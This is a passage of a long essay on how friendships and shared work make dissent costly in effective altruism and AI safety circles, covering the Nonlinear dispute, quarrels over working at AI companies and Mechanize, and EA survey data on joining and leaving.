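| Food | When Alice had covid, nobody would fetch her vegan food and she barely ate for two days | The house had vegan food, and Woods went out for more while ill herself | Woods bought mashed potatoes. Messages show that the brothers ordered a burger the next evening, but Alice disputes receiving it |
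| Pay | Chloe agreed to a salary of about $75,000 but got $1,000 a month and expenses | A contract and a recorded interview describe the $1,000 and the expenses | Chloe knew the terms. The two sides disagree about what the expenses were worth |

The second row matters most for judging how hard it was to leave. Nonlinear had good evidence that Alice and Chloe met plenty of people, but as Brennan noticed, nearly all of it concerned effective altruists, especially well-known ones in AI safety. The founders thought inviting such people to stay was among the most useful things anyone could do. They also invited other friends and relatives, but gave them lower priority. A worker in this house could have a full social life and still make few friends who could help her if she fell out with effective altruism.

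*Effective Aspersions* (TracingWoodgrains, 2023) argued that Chloe had no serious grounds for complaint about her pay, because she accepted terms that Nonlinear had explained. Its pseudonymous author had served in the US Air Force and as a Mormon missionary, and valued both experiences despite having little control over food or lodging. That is a fair reply to the idea that nobody could sensibly accept such a job. But the author also thought Nonlinear was wrong to treat benefits as equivalent to pay, and had saved more in the Air Force once it paid a housing allowance in cash.

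Nonlinear said it always paid on time. Its own screenshots show Alice's April stipend arriving in mid-June and her May stipend in July. Nonlinear had sent the April payment on time, but a verification check seems to have delayed it. Woods said the May payment was late because Alice had wanted space.

Neither side's summary of the other is fully reliable. Pace suggested that Chloe had risked jail by driving without a licence, but the penalty was a $50 fine. He also wrote that Alice was the only person to go through Nonlinear's programme for starting new charities, but there were several others. Brennan considered these typical mistakes for someone new to investigative journalism, but was harsher about Woods, who repeatedly put her own paraphrases of Pace and Chloe in quotation marks. Woods also once attributed a remark of Pace's to Chloe and then rebutted it.

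### Leaving the house

According to *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, an employee once asked Spartz for advice on behalf of a friend who was secretly looking for another job. He immediately said he now had to suspect the employee herself of planning to leave, and added that he got angry with people who left him for a job that was no better. She became very afraid of quitting.

Chloe left with help from a friend outside the household, who was horrified by her description of the job and offered to pay for her flights. Chloe promised to book one by a certain date, and did. When she resigned, she began by saying that the decision was final, because she feared that her reasons for leaving would not be strong enough in a negotiation. Months of bargaining over lifts and shopping may have led her to expect that she would be talked into staying.

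Alice had a harder time, because her job, savings and hopes for the future depended on the same dispute. She thought she was founding her own organization and expected $100,000 of FTX's money to make her financially independent. Then Woods told her the money would stay in Nonlinear's account. Nonlinear says Alice was only ever managing one of its projects and tried to take control of its funds. Brennan didn't decide who was right but thought Nonlinear had sent mixed signals, since new charities often keep their money with a parent organization at first.

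Alice told Pace that she had €700 left when she quit. Nonlinear replies that she also owned a business that, by her own account, earned about $3,000 a month. Nonlinear paid her about €2,900 in the week she left. Pace described this as salary, while Nonlinear says it was for expenses she had not reported in the usual way. Nonlinear also offered to pay for a room in London for a week, and to arrange rooms with its friends if she promised not to tell them lies about Nonlinear.

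The last offer is the clearest lever in this case. Nonlinear could reasonably object to a guest slandering it to its own friends. But someone who needed a bed that week would have had to accept Nonlinear's view of what counted as a lie, or at least avoid saying anything it might dispute. Pace considered it unacceptable to attach this condition to basic help for someone in such need.

### "I don't say bad things about you"

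Woods told Pace that she expected to have a rule with her employees: "I don't say bad things about you, you don't say bad things about me." In a small field where jobs depend on references, this rule puts much more pressure on the employee than on the employer, although it sounds fair because it applies to both.

Nonlinear says 75 other people applied for Chloe's job, so it would still have plenty of candidates if one former worker turned against it, but a worker at the start of her career may have only one or two bosses who can recommend her. The cost formula has so far assumed that a dissenter can count on *a*, the value of the best replacement, but a former boss can reduce it after she has left. Ruth, the invented employee with a husband and friends outside the community, valued her job at 50 points and the next best one at 40. If a bad reference left her with only a job worth 20, her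 possible loss would rise from 10 points to 30. At a 10% risk, her expected loss would be 3 points, the same as the value she placed on speaking honestly, so even someone with a full life elsewhere might keep quiet.

The rule also harms people who never agreed to it. Applicants can't learn from former workers what the job is like, and a boss who has promised to say nothing bad will give other employers much the same account of a good worker and a poor one. One person who had worked for Woods told Pace to be suspicious of any reference from someone "who's never been below Kat in power." Woods's strongly positive references might all have been sincere and still been poor evidence of how she treated staff.

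Woods did give references about Alice. She told Pace that she advised people not to hire or fund Alice, and called Alice dangerous for the community. After Alice left, Woods also sent her messages that Pace read as a veiled threat to her career. Nonlinear says that Alice had been spreading damaging falsehoods for months, and that Woods was warning that she would have to defend herself with the truth. It complains of a double standard in which people call a junior person brave for telling her side but accuse a senior person of retaliating for doing the same.

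This objection is sound for false statements, since a boss accused of not paying wages must be able to produce the receipts. But Woods's rule covered "bad things", which include true ones. Nonlinear also alleges that Alice had a long history of false accusations, but it published nothing that would let readers check. Brennan replied that if Woods believed this, she should have warned people long before, instead of offering silence in exchange for silence. Brennan thought hard about whether the workers' fear of retaliation was justified and ended up confused about what retaliation is.

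The fear affected what they did. Chloe was unable to work for a few months and didn't know whom she could safely tell. She seriously considered leaving both effective altruism and AI safety to avoid running into the founders, because a quarrel with one small employer had made a whole field feel closed to her. Nonlinear did not publish either woman's name, but its reply included private details of Alice's medical history, which Brennan thought went far beyond any acceptable response to criticism. Publishing those details could also make other workers more careful about what they confide to a boss who is also a friend.

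Some commenters on *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* defended informal arrangements in general. One had happily worked without contracts for people in effective altruism, trusting that anyone who cheated would lose their reputation once the victim told her friends. The commenter therefore thought silencing critics was among the worst things Nonlinear was accused of. Another commenter had trusted a verbal agreement with an organization central to the movement, and said it had cost them many thousands of dollars, caused months of misery, and left them feeling unsafe telling people what had happened. Informal trust works only if the injured person can complain, so it protects people less when they have more to lose by complaining.

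Commenters also recalled that CEA had once let people start trial work before agreeing on their pay, and that MATS had paid many stipends late in the summer of 2022. Both had reportedly improved. But a newcomer who has seen respected organizations do this will find it harder to recognize it as a warning sign elsewhere. One freelancer suggested confirming the terms of a job by email before starting, which takes seconds if both sides agree.

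### The case against the investigation

*Effective Aspersions*, written by someone who had never heard of Nonlinear or Pace before December 2023, argued that Pace's investigation had treated Nonlinear very unfairly. Pace worked for Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, one of the two sites where he published it. Readers trusted him because of his standing and the months he had spent investigating. If Woods could damage a former employee's career with a few words, Pace could damage Woods's career in the same way.

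Pace told the founders less than a week before publication that he planned to write about them. In their three-hour call, about 60 hours before publication, they said that many of his claims were false. They asked for a week to gather evidence. Pace and Oliver Habryka refused, and Nonlinear threatened to sue Lightcone for defamation if it published without waiting. On the last day, Spencer Greenberg, a long-standing member of the community, read a draft and warned of errors, some of which Pace corrected. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted part of the story about Alice's food, but Lightcone decided it was too late to make changes.

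Habryka said that the threat to sue was an attempt at intimidation and justified publishing at once. Pace had also agreed the date with sources who feared that Nonlinear would use any delay to put pressure on them. TracingWoodgrains and Habryka wrote a neutral description of the dilemma, which TracingWoodgrains sent to several journalists. Three replied, including two of TracingWoodgrains's bosses. Katie Herzog said she would have delayed. Jesse Singal thought it depended on how quickly the accused could produce evidence. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* called the extra time a judgement call, but said she would have been very wary of promising sources a publication date.

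The refusal is hard to defend. One more week was short compared with six months of work, and most of the disputed events had only five witnesses, three of whom Pace had barely questioned. His wording mattered as well. He wrote that Woods had asked Alice to bring "a variety of illegal drugs" across a border, some of them recreational. Nonlinear said these were pharmacy medicines, including ADHD tablets, and that Woods dropped the request when they turned out to need a prescription. TracingWoodgrains thought most readers would have pictured drug cartels. Brennan answered that bringing such stimulants into the United States without a prescription is a serious crime, though Woods probably didn't know it.

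Private warnings hurt Nonlinear before Pace wrote anything. From mid-2022, Alice and Chloe told people in the movement about their experiences, and they asked CEA not to pass their complaints on to Nonlinear. CEA then did not invite Nonlinear to present at its conferences. The founders were losing opportunities because of statements they couldn't see or answer until Pace published.

*Effective Aspersions* called for a "mistrial", in which Lightcone would probably retract the post and apologize, arguing that the process had been too unfair for anyone to rely on the result. One commenter on Brennan's review agreed that Pace had rushed the checking, but thought that discarding everything would do harm and that people should weigh the information they had. This seems right, since the shared house, the low cash pay and the overlapping roles don't depend on Pace's word. The commenter also thought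 investigators could safely let the accused check a draft if they first made a commitment that left the accused nothing to gain by retaliating against sources. Another commenter warned that under American law, publishing becomes riskier if a source takes back a claim during such a check. That would give the accused a reason to pressure sources.

After the post appeared, Pace paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each of his own money for their time and courage. Most American newspapers forbid paying sources because it can make their evidence less credible. But both women had already spoken to people without payment, and had spent dozens of hours revisiting events they wanted to forget.

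### What changed afterwards

Woods told Pace in March 2023, before his investigation had properly begun, that she would no longer live with her employees. Nonlinear later said that all its staff would work remotely, that it would not pay people in the same way again, and that it would hire assistants only if they had already done such work. It also stopped taking interns after some objected to working unpaid. Nonlinear doesn't accept that it mistreated anyone, but it says the experiment went badly.

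Pace ended his investigation within days of publishing and said he would not work with Nonlinear. Brennan didn't think the founders were evil or that the movement should expel them, but advised inexperienced people not to work for them. Brennan also proposed that employers pay their workers in money and not be their friends, landlords and mentors all at once. A commenter whom Woods had coached regularly for a year found the coaching very helpful, and thought nobody had tried to weigh the good Nonlinear had done. Lightcone had said it was preparing an answer to Nonlinear's reply, but almost a year and a half later TracingWoodgrains noted that none had appeared.

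Chloe was glad that Nonlinear had stopped living with its staff, but she thinks something more fundamental than the living arrangements was to blame for what happened. Nonlinear says that everyone who has worked for it since she and Alice left has given it a positive review overall. If those reviews are frank, the founders have been much easier to work for when they don't live with their staff, which suggests that the shared house caused much of the harm. But these workers may need a reference from their boss, and the reviews are weaker evidence if that kept them from criticising Nonlinear.

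## Disagreement over AI companies: pause campaigners, Mechanize and broken friendships

After leaving Nonlinear, Chloe considered giving up AI safety to avoid running into two people. Anyone who objects to the companies building the most powerful AI has far more people to avoid. Many of the researchers who worry about AI work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they have friends throughout the field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without several close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company.

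Some of these ties go back to the mid-2010s, when Dario and Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, lived in an effective altruist group house with Holden Karnofsky, the first chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in 2017 and now works at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, and it is Transformer's main funder. A researcher who calls Anthropic reckless may therefore be criticizing a company that employs both her best friend and the former head of her funder.

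### How the network shapes prestige

A student can end up working on what Anthropic values without trying to please anyone there. Many trainees have recently chosen mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of an AI model are doing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave more ordinary reasons: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. Both explanations could be true. But the fashion can change. In the week Transformer published its article, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of this work.

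The same few donors, most with ties to effective altruism, pay for training programmes such as MATS and ARENA. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Many researchers then publish on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, they must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. A newcomer can therefore get her training, salary and readers from people who know one another.

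This arrangement saves a lot of time. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that considering someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is like three years in other fields. Universities are slower, but their reviewers are more likely to be strangers with no reason to protect the author's friends.

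Employees inside the companies also have to think about what their employer will let them publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that people became reluctant to start projects that might not be approved. This person still feared professional retaliation and asked for anonymity. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled their conflicts of interest in good faith, but an honest researcher still has to decide whether to tell a friend that his employer is endangering everyone.

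### Holly Elmore's farewell

Holly Elmore spent years in effective altruism before she decided to speak bluntly about the disagreement over AI companies. She helped build the movement at Harvard, where she earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology, and later worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organization whose main client was Open Philanthropy. She now runs PauseAI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most powerful AI.

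In April 2025, in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore told employees of AI companies that they were deluded if they hoped to change the companies from within. She urged them to quit, although she knew it would be hard to give up the money and prestige. Two months later, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts she began in 2022, she also criticized people outside the companies. She saw fear in their eyes when they considered opposing the companies, and thought they were afraid of losing face with an inner circle. She felt "like a spurned lover who can't believe the love wasn't real."

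Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that courage was a problem and said he had struggled with it when he worked at OpenAI. He thought the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that this might well kill everyone, and that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think they are immune. His reply is better evidence than Elmore's reading of other people's faces because he was describing his own behaviour.

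Elmore called her farewell to the EA Forum *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*. She admitted that she had been a hypocrite to tell AI company employees they couldn't change their employers from within while she was trying to change effective altruism from within. She called the whole movement complicit in building a technology that could end the world, and said that people could now work with PauseAI only on PauseAI's terms. She would not go to parties where she had to be nice to people from the companies, or be friends with anyone who worked for one, although employees could still contact her for help in leaving or to pass on damaging information.

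Elmore was objecting to a community where friendship with company staff keeps people quiet, but her last condition uses friendship in the same way. It gives an employee who values her friendship a reason to resign that is unrelated to whether the work is harmful. She is open about the condition, which makes it fairer than an unspoken one, and her offer of help would make leaving easier. But most employees probably wouldn't give up a career to keep one friend. Suppose an employee has ten close friends, and four of them think he should quit. If he stays and all four follow Elmore's example, he is left with six friends, none of whom think he should quit. Leverage's members likewise became more isolated when outsiders treated them with contempt.

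Someone who had donated $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of Elmore's earlier posts, told her it was a mistake to write off people like them. Others cited a poll of EA Forum users in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, and another 21% would support one if AI crossed some threshold. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up. The poll is good evidence against the claim that the movement wants faster AI, but one commenter noticed that Elmore was mainly accusing people who think AI companies may kill everyone and stay friendly with them anyway. The commenter suspected she might be right, and thought fear of social risk was the main reason so few people openly opposed taking jobs at AI companies.

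### What campaigning cost her

Elmore says that funders turned down her grant applications because they disliked protests. In Shapira's 2026 interview, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore added that the reasons Open Philanthropy gave her for not funding work on a pause made no sense to her. A funder can reject a campaign because it expects the campaign to fail, so a rejection alone isn't evidence of punishment. She would find it hard to tell the difference, though, because she used to work with these people and couldn't get a straight answer from them.

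Fellow campaigners could hurt her too. In February 2024 she organized a protest outside OpenAI. Her press release had confused the company's charter with its usage policy, which made its new work with the Pentagon sound like a more serious breach of its principles. She corrected the mistake before the protest. Mikhail Samin, who took part, then sent her a draft that argued the messaging was still deceptive and the community needed a way to stop one person from making such decisions. Elmore, who had helped him with his projects and shown him around Berkeley, spent what should have been a celebration sobbing in a bathroom.

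Samin replied that he accepted the original error as an honest mistake. He objected to the final wording, which he thought had led people to believe that OpenAI was working on military uses of AI, when it was working with the Pentagon's research agency on cybersecurity tools. He was saddened by how much he had upset Elmore. Checking a protest's claims is reasonable, and Elmore wanted accuracy too. The criticism hurt her more because it came from someone she thought was a friend and supporter.

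She told Shapira that the final betrayal was LessWrong's muted response in 2025 to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She had expected people who feared AI to help promote Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but they seemed more interested in critiques of it. According to Shapira, the LessWrong team replied that the site exists to share new ideas and that its readers already knew Yudkowsky's. By the time of the interview, Elmore had moved to Washington, where she works with voters and elected officials. When she left effective altruism, she already had her own organization and supporters.

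### A goodbye about money

Another former member's goodbye post on the Forum focused more on motives than tactics. The writer thought the community had a strong taboo against questioning members' motives, although many members had become rich or moved close to power through AI companies. The writer had met a woman on a dating app who feared that AI would worsen inequality but still wanted to work at Anthropic, to secure a share of the future before it was too late. At two rationalist gatherings, the writer pressed people about their motives and felt that most eventually admitted to wanting money and power.

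This is weak evidence of what most members want. People often admit to mixed motives when pressed, and one person pointed out in reply that most effective altruists don't work on AI at all, and that nearly all of those doing direct work in other fields earn low salaries. But the sums at AI companies are now large enough to affect sincere people. Shapira put Anthropic's value at more than $1 trillion in 2026. An employee who owned one hundred-thousandth of a $1 trillion company would have $10 million on paper. If she resigned, she could usually keep the shares she had already earned, so she would still have a financial reason to want the company to do well.

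A taboo on discussing motives has a reasonable purpose, since nobody can disprove a charge of greed and such charges quickly end a debate. But it also protects rich and powerful people most. A Forum member who posts as sapphire thought people criticized the powerful too little and ordinary members far too much, and that criticizing Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money supports much of the movement, was brave for anyone who relied on that money.

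The writer of the goodbye post left every group chat with too many rationalists or effective altruists and broke off many friendships, keeping a short list of people they still wanted to speak to. Afterwards, the writer's shoulders were less tense and their hands stopped shaking. In the cost formula, *v* had become negative for those friendships, so losing them was a relief. The post doesn't describe anyone threatening to drop the writer for disagreeing.

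### The case for working inside

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. In a long explanation, he wrote that companies like Anthropic had a significant chance of destroying humanity's whole future. Elmore replied with one word, "Sellout." In *The moral critic of the AI industry*, a December 2025 interview with Elmore, the interviewer recalls thinking that Carlsmith deserved at least some understanding, then wondering after her reply whether this was too forgiving.

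Elmore told Shapira that Carlsmith was much loved in the movement and that his decision had reassured other people at Anthropic about their own. She can't know what they thought, but a respected friend's choice plausibly makes the same choice easier for others. Carlsmith's careful list of objections could make it easier still, because a reader may feel that someone thoughtful has already dealt with them.

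People who defend these jobs give practical reasons. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models, though some employees report little more access than academics have. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this would be harder now. Elmore says that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told her he favored commitments that would bind a company to act if its models became dangerous. She responds that Anthropic has since dropped two sets of such commitments.

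One commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* had not seen company staff inevitably become corrupt. The commenter thought employees could usefully imagine themselves as a supervillain's henchmen to check whether they had missed something, but objected to presenting this as the deep truth about them. Another commenter took no position on whether people should accept these jobs, but thought they probably underestimate how much money and prestige will change their own judgement and overestimate how much they will change anyone else's. Someone considering an offer could take that warning seriously without believing that everyone at the company is dishonest.

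Shapira suggested that, as a test, a recruit could ask Anthropic for the right to say publicly that she works there and that somebody should stop the company. He didn't know of anyone who had got such terms. If the company agreed, she could keep her salary, colleagues and access while openly disagreeing with its main activity. If it refused, she would learn something about her influence before moving house or making friends there.

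### Mechanize

The founders of Mechanize angered many of the same people for the opposite reason. In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy. Their new company would build simulated workplaces and training data to teach AI to do people's jobs. Its goal was to automate the whole economy as soon as possible.

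Barnett had made his views public before he started a company to speed up AI. In April 2024 he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he began in 2020, that making AI safe would probably be fairly easy and that speeding AI up was plausibly better than delaying it. The post scored 134 points. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Forum member, disagreed with parts of it but thanked him for keeping these ideas in the discussion. Forum readers were more hostile a year later, when Barnett defended the company there. His comment had fallen to −1 when Chris Leong, one of his critics, asked people to stop downvoting it so that others could hear him out.

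Several critics thought this distinction was fair. One pointed out that a free society lets philosophers argue that existence is bad but still arrests murderers. People who think faster AI could kill them have good reason to treat a company differently from an essay. But the distinction also makes Barnett's popularity in 2024 poor evidence of how much disagreement the community would accept from someone who acted on their views.

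Elmore publicly called Barnett a sellout and a traitor. The more specific charge was that he had used money meant for AI safety to prepare a business that would work against it. Barnett denied this, saying that the company was new and separately funded and would not make meaningful use of tools or data from his earlier jobs. Leong thought the word "meaningful" could still allow a lot of use. Barnett found it unfair that people kept questioning him without evidence after his denial, and he compared the reaction to a cult's. He later agreed that the comparison had inflamed the argument unnecessarily.

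The other reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *You Better Mechanize* were less uniform than Barnett's complaint suggests. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risk, expressed huge respect for the founders' earlier work but was sad about the new company. The AI researcher Richard Ngo first described them as part of the AI safety community. Besiroglu disputed this, but after they talked, Ngo still thought the founders had benefited from the community. Tao Lin, who had known all three for years, said they had never seemed especially committed to safety. "I don't feel betrayed, we were allies in one context, but no longer," Lin wrote. Oliver Habryka thought Epoch had clearly presented itself as caring about safety, and cited a statement its director, Jaime Sevilla, had made three months earlier that he took AI risks seriously.

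Sevilla said he had gradually become more sceptical of the risks and had tried to be open about it, but that explaining every change of mind took a lot of time. One commenter asked whether an organization should return unspent donations if its views change. Another wondered whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that now concentrates on AI, would also owe refunds. A strict refund rule would punish people for changing their minds, which is a bad incentive for a research group. Donors can protect themselves better by agreeing with the organization in advance on what their money is for.

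The damage to trust may also affect people who had nothing to do with Mechanize. Leong argued that funders would now hesitate to support forecasters who doubt the usual view of AI risk, in case they later used what they had learned to speed AI up. Other sceptics might then lose jobs because of what Barnett did with his. A cautious funder could hire only people who expect powerful AI soon, but another commenter asked how such a group could produce good forecasts.

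Barnett's comments describe insults, suspicion and a hostile atmosphere, but don't mention losing friends or a home. He and his co-founders could withstand the hostility because they had each other and wealthy backers. One investor, Marcus Abramovitch, was active on the EA Forum and argued there that Elmore was too fringe to count as a prominent member. Ozzie Gooen, who also commented, did not want Mechanize's founders and effective altruism to drift further apart, and hoped more discussion might lead the company to do better things.

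In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they wanted to engage with critics who said their work would destroy the world. Someone else who liked the essay reposted it on the EA Forum. The founders had lost much of the community's trust and goodwill, but people there were still reading and discussing their arguments. Elmore and Barnett both felt that the community had turned on them, although she thought it was too friendly to AI companies and he thought it was too hostile to faster AI development.

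### The case for staying friends

Michelle Hutchinson, a long-standing effective altruist, had already argued in 2024 that people should not choose their friends by how much good the friendship does. She was writing after the collapse of FTX, when some people in the movement wondered whom they should have stopped associating with. Nobody had told her to end a friendship, but she disliked the idea that morality might require it. She proposed treating friendship as a "sacred value", something a person may keep without asking whether giving it up would help others more.

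Hutchinson would still avoid inviting someone to a gathering where they would be bad for other guests, and she accepted that organizers must sometimes exclude people. One commenter made the same distinction, giving the example of a colleague who makes sexist jokes. The commenter would still spend time with him but would keep him away from a dance group, where he could make others less comfortable. By this standard, PauseAI could refuse to let an Anthropic employee help plan its campaigns while Elmore continued to have dinner with him.

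Elmore would answer that the dinner itself does harm, because it lets the employee feel that he is still part of the effort to make AI safe. She told Shapira that she put the chance of disaster at 50–60%. Few people would feel obliged to stay friends with someone they believed was helping to endanger their family, and she is entitled to choose her own company. But the employee may have taken the job because he thinks it makes disaster less likely. If so, he and Elmore both want to prevent disaster and disagree about how, and he is more likely to change his mind if people who disagree with him still have dinner with him.

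Hutchinson acknowledged that her policy might make others think her too trusting, and that she would do little to help if the community ever needed to shun someone. She also found it easier than most people to keep different parts of a relationship separate, and had stayed close to a friend while they were working together badly. A junior researcher whose friend reviews her grant application can't separate the friendship from the review by herself. Even if he promises to stay friends whatever she says about Anthropic, she needs someone else to read the application.

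## What surveys show about friends, joining and leaving

Several people in the cases so far got most of their friends, work and standing from one community, but these cases are too few to show how common that is. The best figures come from the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities, Holly Elmore's former employer, runs every year or two. Nobody knows how well the 2,078 people who took part in 2024 represent the whole movement, and the researchers suspect that less involved people are less likely to answer. There seems to be no comparable survey of people who work on AI safety.

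### Friends as a way in

In 2024, the most common answer, given by 17.9% of respondents, was that they had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, down from 22.6% in *EA Survey 2022*. About a quarter of women had first heard of it this way, compared with 15% of men. Another 15.8% of respondents had first heard of it from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Personal contact matters more for getting people involved. When respondents could choose as many factors as they liked, 45% said contact with effective altruists had been important. The figure was about 30% in surveys from 2014 to 2020. It was much higher among highly engaged people, such as those who had been to a main conference, organized a meetup or taken a job at an EA organization.

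| Answers in 2024 | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact was important for getting involved | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| Chose no source of a valuable new personal connection in the past year | 12.6% | 54.5% |
| Average satisfaction with the community, out of 10 | 7.33 | 6.83 |
| Involvement had improved their mental health | 39.9% | 32.9% |
| Involvement had harmed their mental health | 18.3% | 8.9% |

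The first row fits what sociologists found about recruitment through friends, but it can't show that friendship caused the commitment. People who spend years in a movement make friends there, and may later overstate how much those friends influenced their decision to join.

### How many people have most of their friends there

Rethink Priorities last asked in 2019 how many effective altruists people knew "well enough to (hypothetically) ask for a personal favor," and later dropped the question for lack of space. Of the 1,580 people who answered, 26% said none, 25% said one or two, and 18% said more than ten. The share who knew more than ten was 61% at the highest of five levels of engagement, 14% at the next level, and under 2% at the three lower levels.

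People like the invented Daniel, who has nearly all his friends in the community, are therefore unusual in the movement as a whole but may be fairly common at its centre. The question covered only friends in the movement, so someone with a dozen friends there and two dozen elsewhere gave the same answer as someone with the same dozen and no others. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of *v* for friendship in the formula for the cost of dissent, but doesn't measure *a*.

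Unlike Daniel, nearly three in ten of those who named a barrier to deeper involvement in 2019 said they had no close friends in the movement, and 44% of those who wanted to do more wanted to socialize with other members. Most respondents don't seem to depend on the movement for work either. In 2024, only 29% said their main way of doing good was working full time on an important problem, and some of them will have had employers outside the movement.

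### Satisfied members and their complaints

People who answer the survey mostly like the community. Their average satisfaction was 7.11 out of 10 in 2024, slightly down from 7.26 in 2020. Most (86%) thought they were likely to still be involved in three years, and 5% thought it unlikely. About 37% said involvement had improved their mental health, and 14% said it had worsened. Curzi's months of terror at Leverage were clearly not typical of people's experience in effective altruism.

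One result does support Banerjee's complaint about Columbia. Respondents who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied with the community. Among supporters of work on global poverty, satisfaction was highest for those who gave it a middling priority and lower for those who gave it top priority. People who disagree with the prevailing view may be having a harder time socially, but they could also be disappointed that the movement's choices don't reflect their priorities, even if nobody treats them badly.

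A smaller survey, from December 2023 and January 2024, found a less satisfied community. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports average satisfaction of 6.77 among the 398 respondents. Over the previous year, 39% had become less engaged and 29% more engaged. The researchers invited all respondents, including satisfied ones, to give reasons for dissatisfaction, and 304 did. Of these, 22% named the movement's choice of causes as a very important reason, 20% its leadership, 19% problems with diversity and inclusion, and 18% its scandals. Most complaints about scandals concerned the collapse of FTX. Only 3% named scandals involving harassment, and 1% named Nonlinear.

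The events that produced some of the longest public arguments were not what bothered most members, though they may still have frightened the people most exposed to them. A member can be satisfied overall and still keep quiet about one doubt because her housemate works at Anthropic, and none of these survey questions would show that.

### Why people lose interest or leave

Most information about people who leave comes from people who stayed. In 2019, 27% of survey respondents knew someone who had once been engaged in effective altruism and no longer was. The figure was 72% among respondents who knew more than ten members well. When explaining why the person had left, 31% chose a lack of interest in the ideas, 30% bad experiences with other effective altruists, 28% a lack of concrete things to do, and 25% a lack of friends who shared the interest. Respondents could choose more than one reason.

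Bad experiences and "I don't know" both came up more often when the person who left had been at the highest level of engagement. Someone who was hurt by mutual friends may well explain leaving more vaguely to those friends than to a stranger.

People gave more mundane reasons for their own loss of interest. In the same survey, 18% said they had become less interested over the past year. The most common reason was being busy, followed by disagreement with the movement's priorities and a feeling that they had little more to gain from it. These results leave out anyone who had lost too much interest to fill in the survey.

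For *Retention in EA Part I*, Ben West of CEA interviewed about 20 people whom his colleagues and other interviewees recommended as knowing about retention. Eleven said engaged members leave because they can't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or personal conflict, 7 mentioned a big life event, and 5 mentioned burnout or mental health. One suggested that some personal conflict is almost always involved when a heavily engaged person leaves.

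Twelve respondents mentioned friends and community as a reason people stay, 7 mentioned career benefits and only 6 mentioned a moral wish to have an impact. The last figure is strikingly low because the movement's own staff considered these respondents well informed, though the respondents may have thought the moral motive too obvious to mention. Friends and community are therefore the benefit most likely to keep satisfied members, and also the hardest to replace for a member who is unhappy.

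### The people who don't answer

Rethink Priorities can sometimes match a person's responses across two surveys by login or email address. Of the roughly 3,200 people it could have matched from 2022, about 77% did not appear in the 2024 data. Many of them may have ignored the second survey or changed their address, but this group would also include anyone who had left in disgust, and there is no way to tell which people those are.

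An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a community has 100 members and 20 leave over a few years, 15 of them unhappy. Of the 80 who stay, 8 are unhappy. A researcher emails all 100. Of those who stayed, 40 reply, including 4 of the unhappy ones, but only one of those who left does, and she is unhappy. The researcher has 41 answers, 5 of them from unhappy people, and reports that 12% are unhappy. The true figure is 23%, and the survey missed 14 of the 15 people who left unhappy.

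Suppose two of those 15 publish long accounts of what went wrong, and nobody else writes anything. Someone who reads only the accounts will think everybody had a bad time. Reading both the survey and the accounts is better than reading either alone, but averaging them would not give 23%, because nobody knows how many people each source missed.

Most people who leave probably never publish anything. *Project Idea*, by the pseudonymous Leftism virtue cafe, proposed interviewing them for this reason. Current members who write good criticism may improve the movement, gain a reputation and even get a job. People who are leaving have usually stopped hoping for improvement and no longer need the reputation. They would also have to explain a vague discomfort to people who want evidence and a probability estimate. And if their friends, ambitions and diet came from the movement, they have a new life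 to build, which is a better use of their time than writing criticism.

The last point suggests that the people who lost most have written the fewest accounts. Those who did write generally had a purpose that they still cared about after leaving. Banerjee wanted student groups to change, Elmore wanted to shame people who were friendly with AI companies, and Curzi's essay made it easier for others from Leverage to speak. People who lost interest or left on good terms have no such purpose.

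One piece of evidence suggests that surveys don't miss all the unhappiness. If the least satisfied people kept leaving, those who remained from the early years should be happier than newcomers. Someone pointed out in the discussion of *Updates on community health survey results* that the opposite was true in 2024. People who had joined before 2010 had an average satisfaction of 6.25, compared with 7.55 for those who joined in 2024. Members may grow less satisfied with time, or the earliest ones may always have been harder to please.

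### Figures from AI safety programmes

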